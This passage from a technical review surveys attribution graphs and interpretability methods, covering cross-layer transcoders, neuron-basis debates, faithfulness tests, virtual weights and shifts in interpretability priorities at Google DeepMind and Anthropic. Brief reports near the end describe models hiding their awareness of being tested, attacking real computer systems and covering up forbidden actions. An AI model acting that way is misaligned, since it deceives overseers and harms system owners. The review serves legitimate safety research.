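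In Haiku, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents facts about someone, something may have wrongly turned off the "can't answer" features. A standard graph can't show this because it leaves out inactive features. Researchers can add them by hand, but only if they already suspect which of the tens of millions matter.

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining every feature active in at least one prompt of a pair. Using contrastive pairs narrows the search greatly, but the researcher has to guess in advance which contrast matters. Much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they can reveal a mechanism nobody was looking for, as the "B O M B" graph did.

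They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, by switching off each active feature in turn and seeing which others come on. This requires no hypothesis, but it takes a separate experiment for each active feature, and there are about a hundred at every token position. It would also miss a feature with two strong suppressors. If a second source contributed another −6 in the example, removing either source would still leave the sum at −2.

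A later result suggests that the search might also return too many candidates. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, typically 16 out of 32,768. In 74–89% of cases in small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the total squared change. A standard graph misses every feature that enters. However, many of these features had probably been just below the cutoff, and being close to a cutoff doesn't make a feature important. The rate may also be lower in Anthropic's CLTs, where each feature has its own threshold instead of competing for a fixed number of places.

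Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts the new score of every feature, active or not, when one feature is switched off, and then reapplies the cutoff. For one pair of autoencoders, this lowered the median error in predicting the features' new values from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But in a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, the margin graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting how the model's output would change. The features that became active or inactive added up to a larger change than the actual change in output. Rerunning the model with the feature switched off was also faster than using the margin graph.

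So some of the features' switching on and off seems to come from the dictionary rather than the model. Li's comparison of autoencoders trained from different random starting points is consistent with this. When a graph was transferred from one autoencoder to another and only the active features were kept, much of its content was lost. The lost content was on features just below the activation cutoff.

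### Features that are too narrow

Researchers often find that a dictionary has many features for special cases of a general concept but no single feature for the concept itself, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if "New York" already has its own feature, the penalty is lower when that feature also carries the information "US city" than when a second feature activates.

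To see how far splitting goes, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They had labelled features as "say X" in their case studies, and a true "say 'during'" feature should be active on all twelve prompts, but no single feature was. Features from larger CLTs tended to be less general. Each feature may well represent something sensible, such as one kind of context that calls for "during", but a researcher who wants the general concept has to merge the features into a supernode by hand. A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation.

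Some broad features survive splitting. Chen and Batson's April post examines the ten features active on the largest share of tokens in Haiku's 30-million-feature CLT. Researchers had often dismissed such dense features as noise. The six with plausible interpretations include features for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence or clause could end. Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable features this broad in so large a dictionary, and they suspect that the other four also have a role. This doesn't contradict the "during" result, because most of the features they could interpret concern punctuation and grammar, and a dictionary can have a general feature for commas without having one for saying a particular word.

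The post also gives a reason to be cautious about applying results about autoencoders to transcoders. Other researchers had found that dense features in autoencoders tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, but the dense CLT features don't. Those for content words, newlines and commas point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

### Dictionaries with several levels

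Ameisen and colleagues expect the solution to be a hierarchical dictionary, with both general and specific features. The best-known candidate is the Matryoshka autoencoder. During training, a small group of features has to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that contains the first, and so on. The smallest group has too few features to cover special cases, so it should learn broad concepts and keep them when the dictionary grows.

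The results so far are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data with known features. In the harder of its two settings, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 7–9% of the true features, about the same as two non-hierarchical designs, while a fourth design recovered 43%. The hierarchy helped slightly with moderately common features, but the autoencoders missed some of the most common ones, which is a poor sign for a method meant to protect general concepts. One of the two non-hierarchical designs that did about as badly uses JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs.

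*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tried a similar nested design on a Qwen model. Half of the features had to reconstruct the average activation over a whole conversation turn, and all of them together had to reconstruct the activation at each token. The nested autoencoder reconstructed tokens almost as well as an ordinary one, with a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162. It also picked up some things that the ordinary one missed. For example, when a chatbot claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the nested autoencoder had active features for wrong answers to puzzles, while the ordinary one had only features for digits and numerical reasoning.

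But when a language model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, it chose the nested autoencoder's list in at most 31.5% of comparisons. It chose the ordinary autoencoder's list in 60–67%, depending on how the researchers combined features across tokens, and the list from an autoencoder trained only on turn averages in 88%. Putting both levels in one dictionary made the general level noticeably worse.

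### Doing without a dictionary

A more radical option is to build graphs from the model's own neurons, which removes reconstruction error and the need to train a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues included neurons as a baseline in March 2025, setting every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. They found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the remaining neurons at every threshold they tried, but they still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

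Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by instead looking for the smallest set of units that could preserve one behaviour while every other unit was held at its average value. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were nearly enough, comparable to the number of autoencoder features needed. This was possible because they measured neurons inside the MLP layer instead of at its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and used a better attribution method. They also traced how Llama gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, with results similar to Anthropic's "Dallas" example.

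This doesn't overturn the March comparison. Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on a single task and compared them with autoencoders, not CLTs. The March test discarded weakly active neurons regardless of the task and measured whether the rest could replace the whole MLP.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. On this view, neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have usually learned them by association. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and 2–4% are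 not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

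Later in November, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic supported part of this argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about a password cracker and about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

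The most direct objection is about how many neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this per token in 23 open models, keeping the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert untouched, and counting it raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

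Haiku's CLT, by comparison, uses 235 features per token, though the models and the standards of accuracy differ, and the CLT's count is small because it leaves more than a fifth of the computation in error nodes. Still, using neurons seems to remove the error at the expense of leaving far more units to interpret, at least for anyone who wants to explain everything a model does with a token. For a single behaviour, as Arora and colleagues found, a few hundred neurons may be enough.

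testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt: neurons may look tidy because researchers examine them on ordinary text. The post asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The scrambled malware request and "B O M B" are prompts of this kind, and they are where Anthropic's dictionaries did badly. Neurons would leave no error nodes there, but a description based on ordinary text could still be wrong, as the bomb features with too narrow a set of examples were.

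## Whether the graphs are faithful, readable and general

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it matches the original model's outputs by using the same steps. Matching outputs alone doesn't show this, since two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Even if a transcoder reconstructed every MLP output perfectly on its training text, so that its graphs for that text had no error nodes, the graphs could still describe the wrong computation. This matters because two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text may behave differently on unusual text.

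### The same output by other means

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder imitates the model's computation instead of only describing its activations, so it may reach the same outputs by a different method. Training limits how different the method can be, because the transcoder has to match the original model at every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

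Olah's toy model shows that this limit isn't always enough. The original network computes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly the original network's neurons, which use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The sparsity penalty encourages this extra feature because it can replace three active features with one. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so a graph for $p$ would wrongly suggest that the network had memorised it.

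The two mechanisms respond differently when an input changes slightly. In the original, raising the second input changes only the second output. In the transcoder, the same change affects all three outputs, because the memorising feature responds to the sum of the first three inputs. The Jacobian is the table of how sensitive each output is to each input. When Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three inputs stayed slightly distorted. A transcoder might lower this penalty without matching the original mechanism, by using barely active features with large weights. In real models, superposition also adds sensitivities to the Jacobian that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce.

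Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can depart further from the model's own computation because their features can write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph has a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses this path into features in layer 1. For this analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break them.

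But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop. If the original model has the loop too, the CLT graph is simpler because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the same failure in a hand-built network, where the true mechanism is known. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer computes both XORs and its second combines them. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

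The usual sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, adding a second of the same length raises the concatenated length to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Using a second feature instead would bring the total to 2. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the amount added by the extra decoder. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. That fits the explanation, but nobody has a complete true circuit for GPT-2 to compare with.

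### What happens when researchers change a feature

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the effects and the influences were ranked in the same order. The comparison used absolute sizes, so it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition.

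Interventions are also nearly certain to agree with the graph on direct edges, because when attention is frozen, fixed linear weights determine one feature's direct effect on another. Testing indirect effects is more informative. If A excites B and B excites C, for example, suppressing A should weaken C.

A broader test compared how the same change affected activations in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised error of about 0.4. Rescaling the replacement model's effect to the best possible length would still leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the discrepancy at that layer seems to be in direction.

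The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The directions gradually diverged, and the sizes eventually became very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the size errors, because they stop the local replacement model from rescaling its activations after a change, as the original model can. Directions also seemed to get slightly worse as dictionaries grew, which is a problem because a larger dictionary is the obvious way to reduce reconstruction error.

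The interventions in the published case studies look more successful than these figures would suggest, partly because the test was easier. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once, often setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They then checked whether later features and outputs moved in the expected direction. As they acknowledge, the graphs make much finer predictions than this.

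### A known mechanism and random networks

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tried the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

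The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the results were messier. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" mostly promotes years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it can promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another affects the answer only when the starting year is 1711. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. Unexpectedly, another feature promotes even years after odd ones and is also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

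This doesn't prove that the CLT was unfaithful. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured the features' effects on the output one at a time. Many features seemed to do one thing in this test and another in ordinary text, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a broader statistical objection. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested so many points that some matched by chance. The paper collects evidence that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, can also find plausible explanations in untrained networks with random weights.

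Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, so correcting for chance would not be enough. Interventions don't fully solve this, because when two pathways can each produce an answer, an experiment may confirm one and miss the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network as a control, and reporting how uncertain each explanation is.

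Such a control would be useful for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues showed that influence in the graph predicts the effect of switching off a feature better than simpler measures do, but the simpler measures came from the same trained model. The interventions offer some protection, since it would be hard to turn one sensible answer into another in a predicted way in a model with random weights.

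Olah's note suggests another reply, which is that several explanations need not be a problem. If they are all true of the model, choosing a clumsy one only makes the model harder to understand. This reply works when the explanations are compatible, but in the toy model they conflict, because the network either memorised $p$ or it didn't.

### The work of reading a graph

Even a faithful graph has to be small enough for someone to understand. Ameisen and colleagues show what pruning costs for a prompt about "The International Advanced Security Group":

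| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here treats the pruned nodes as errors. Going from 55 nodes to 137 raises it by 0.13, while the next 99 nodes add only 0.04. The researchers picked the default by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable.

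The researchers then group the remaining nodes into supernodes, looking for features that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. This involves a lot of judgement. One supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The team didn't measure how coherent its groups were, or how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. The completeness scores therefore apply only to the detailed graphs, not to the diagrams that most readers look at. Groups are also hard to reuse on another prompt, where different features from the same category may be active.

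Labels are another source of error. When the team studied addition, it mislabelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed the feature's activations in the examples. The feature actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers could catch this mistake by plotting the feature's activation on every two-digit sum. They point out that labelling must be much harder with, say, dozens of slightly different refusal features, which have no such complete test.

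The misleading bomb features in Anthropic's April note are of this kind. Chen and Lindsey found that "google anarchist_cookbook.pdf" activated one of them, a harmful-request feature, at 88.5% of the highest published value, while "How do I make a bomb?" activated it at 78.8%. They advise researchers to consider what kinds of text might be missing from a feature's examples, and to try new prompts by hand or generate ones that activate it strongly.

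Automation could save some of this labour. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Even with better descriptions, such as those Goodfire's AI agents now write for neurons, someone still has to decide which parts of the graph belong together and which path through it matters.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe what an activation contains in words instead of drawing a graph. They train one copy of a language model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they don't trace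 how the model computed the activation, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Researchers could avoid reading a new graph for every prompt if they understood the connections that hold on all of them. For a CLT, the virtual weight from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \right\rangle$$

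where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the features' layers. As in the graphs, this measures how well what the source writes matches what the target looks for, but it leaves out any signal that attention heads carry between positions.

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so they can't all point in perpendicular directions. As a result, almost every pair has some connection, even if the two features are unrelated. A connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an interference weight. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In a sample from the 18-layer model, even some of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

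Their remedy is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source, giving more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the source, $j$ is the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. In an invented example, a target feature for saying the name of a game has activation 2 on two of ten tokens and 0 on the other eight, so $\mathbb{E}[a_j] = 0.4$.

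| Source feature | Virtual weight | When the source is active | $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frisbee" | 0.5 | At 3, on the target's two tokens | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| "tax law" | 3 | Only on other tokens | 0 | 0 |
| "game already named" | −4 | At 1, on three other tokens | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the link from "tax law", which had the largest positive virtual weight but never affected the target. It also removes the inhibitory link from "game already named", which matters a great deal. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 3 on those three tokens and its threshold is 1. "Game already named" lowers the total to −1 and keeps the target off. Because this happens every time, the two features are never active together, and TWERA gives the link a score of zero. This is the global version of the problem with inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge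 that TWERA handles inhibition badly. TWERA can also give a high score to a tiny virtual weight just because two features are often active together.

### Why addition worked

Instead of using TWERA, researchers can restrict the analysis to features from a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features then made sense. Some features detect one of the numbers, "lookup table" features detect a pair such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and others represent a property of the sum. A feature for answers ending in 5, for example, gets input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

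There is a mathematical reason why the model needs the lookup step. Before the threshold, a feature's input $f$ is a constant plus a separate contribution from each number, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

With a threshold of zero, a feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. But then at least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature would also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations.

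For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the answer on others, then combines them to get 95. When the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal values, Haiku answered 98, as though it had kept the size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Doing the same to the final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The paths do seem to be separate, but the intervention's exact effect is harder to predict.

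Addition is unusually suitable because the researchers could test every feature on every possible problem. They had some success elsewhere, finding that many specific categories of harm feed into Haiku's general "harmful requests" features. Most other global connections remained hard to understand.

### How much of the wiring is interference

Turner, Wu and Batson measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They wrote out all the connections between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each weight's "effectiveness", an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For samples of weights, they also measured "helpfulness", how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight.

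When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, and the model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh it. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of all weights helped on average, but the researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness.

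Better filtering probably wouldn't be enough. Turner and colleagues think the bigger problem is the choice of units, and that the same model might look much sparser if described in other units. They also found that effectiveness and TWERA-like measures give quite similar results. Their most accurate measurements take too much compute to run on large models, so nobody knows whether the proportions are the same in a model like Haiku.

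Some uses don't require a complete map of a model's connections. In May 2026, Purvi Goel and two colleagues at Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new focus on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. He argued for judging research by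 proxy tasks with objective results that connect to a concrete safety goal.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate activations into text were making progress. The team also had more urgent work to do. Newer models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what they were "thinking" at the time.

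Both laboratories' decisions could be sound even if attribution graphs are accurate. A method that explains a quarter of prompts after hours of work may be good science but impractical for monitoring a model in daily use.

The case for continuing depends on what simpler methods can't provide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help people set bounds on a model's possible errors, which would make the model usable in high-stakes settings. A monitor that performs well on known failures doesn't provide such a bound, because the next failure may look different. Similarly, Olah explains that faithfulness matters so much because the hope was for explanations that people could deeply trust, even on inputs nobody had tested. Attribution graphs are still far from that standard, but a proxy task can't rule out that a model uses a different mechanism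 on unfamiliar prompts.
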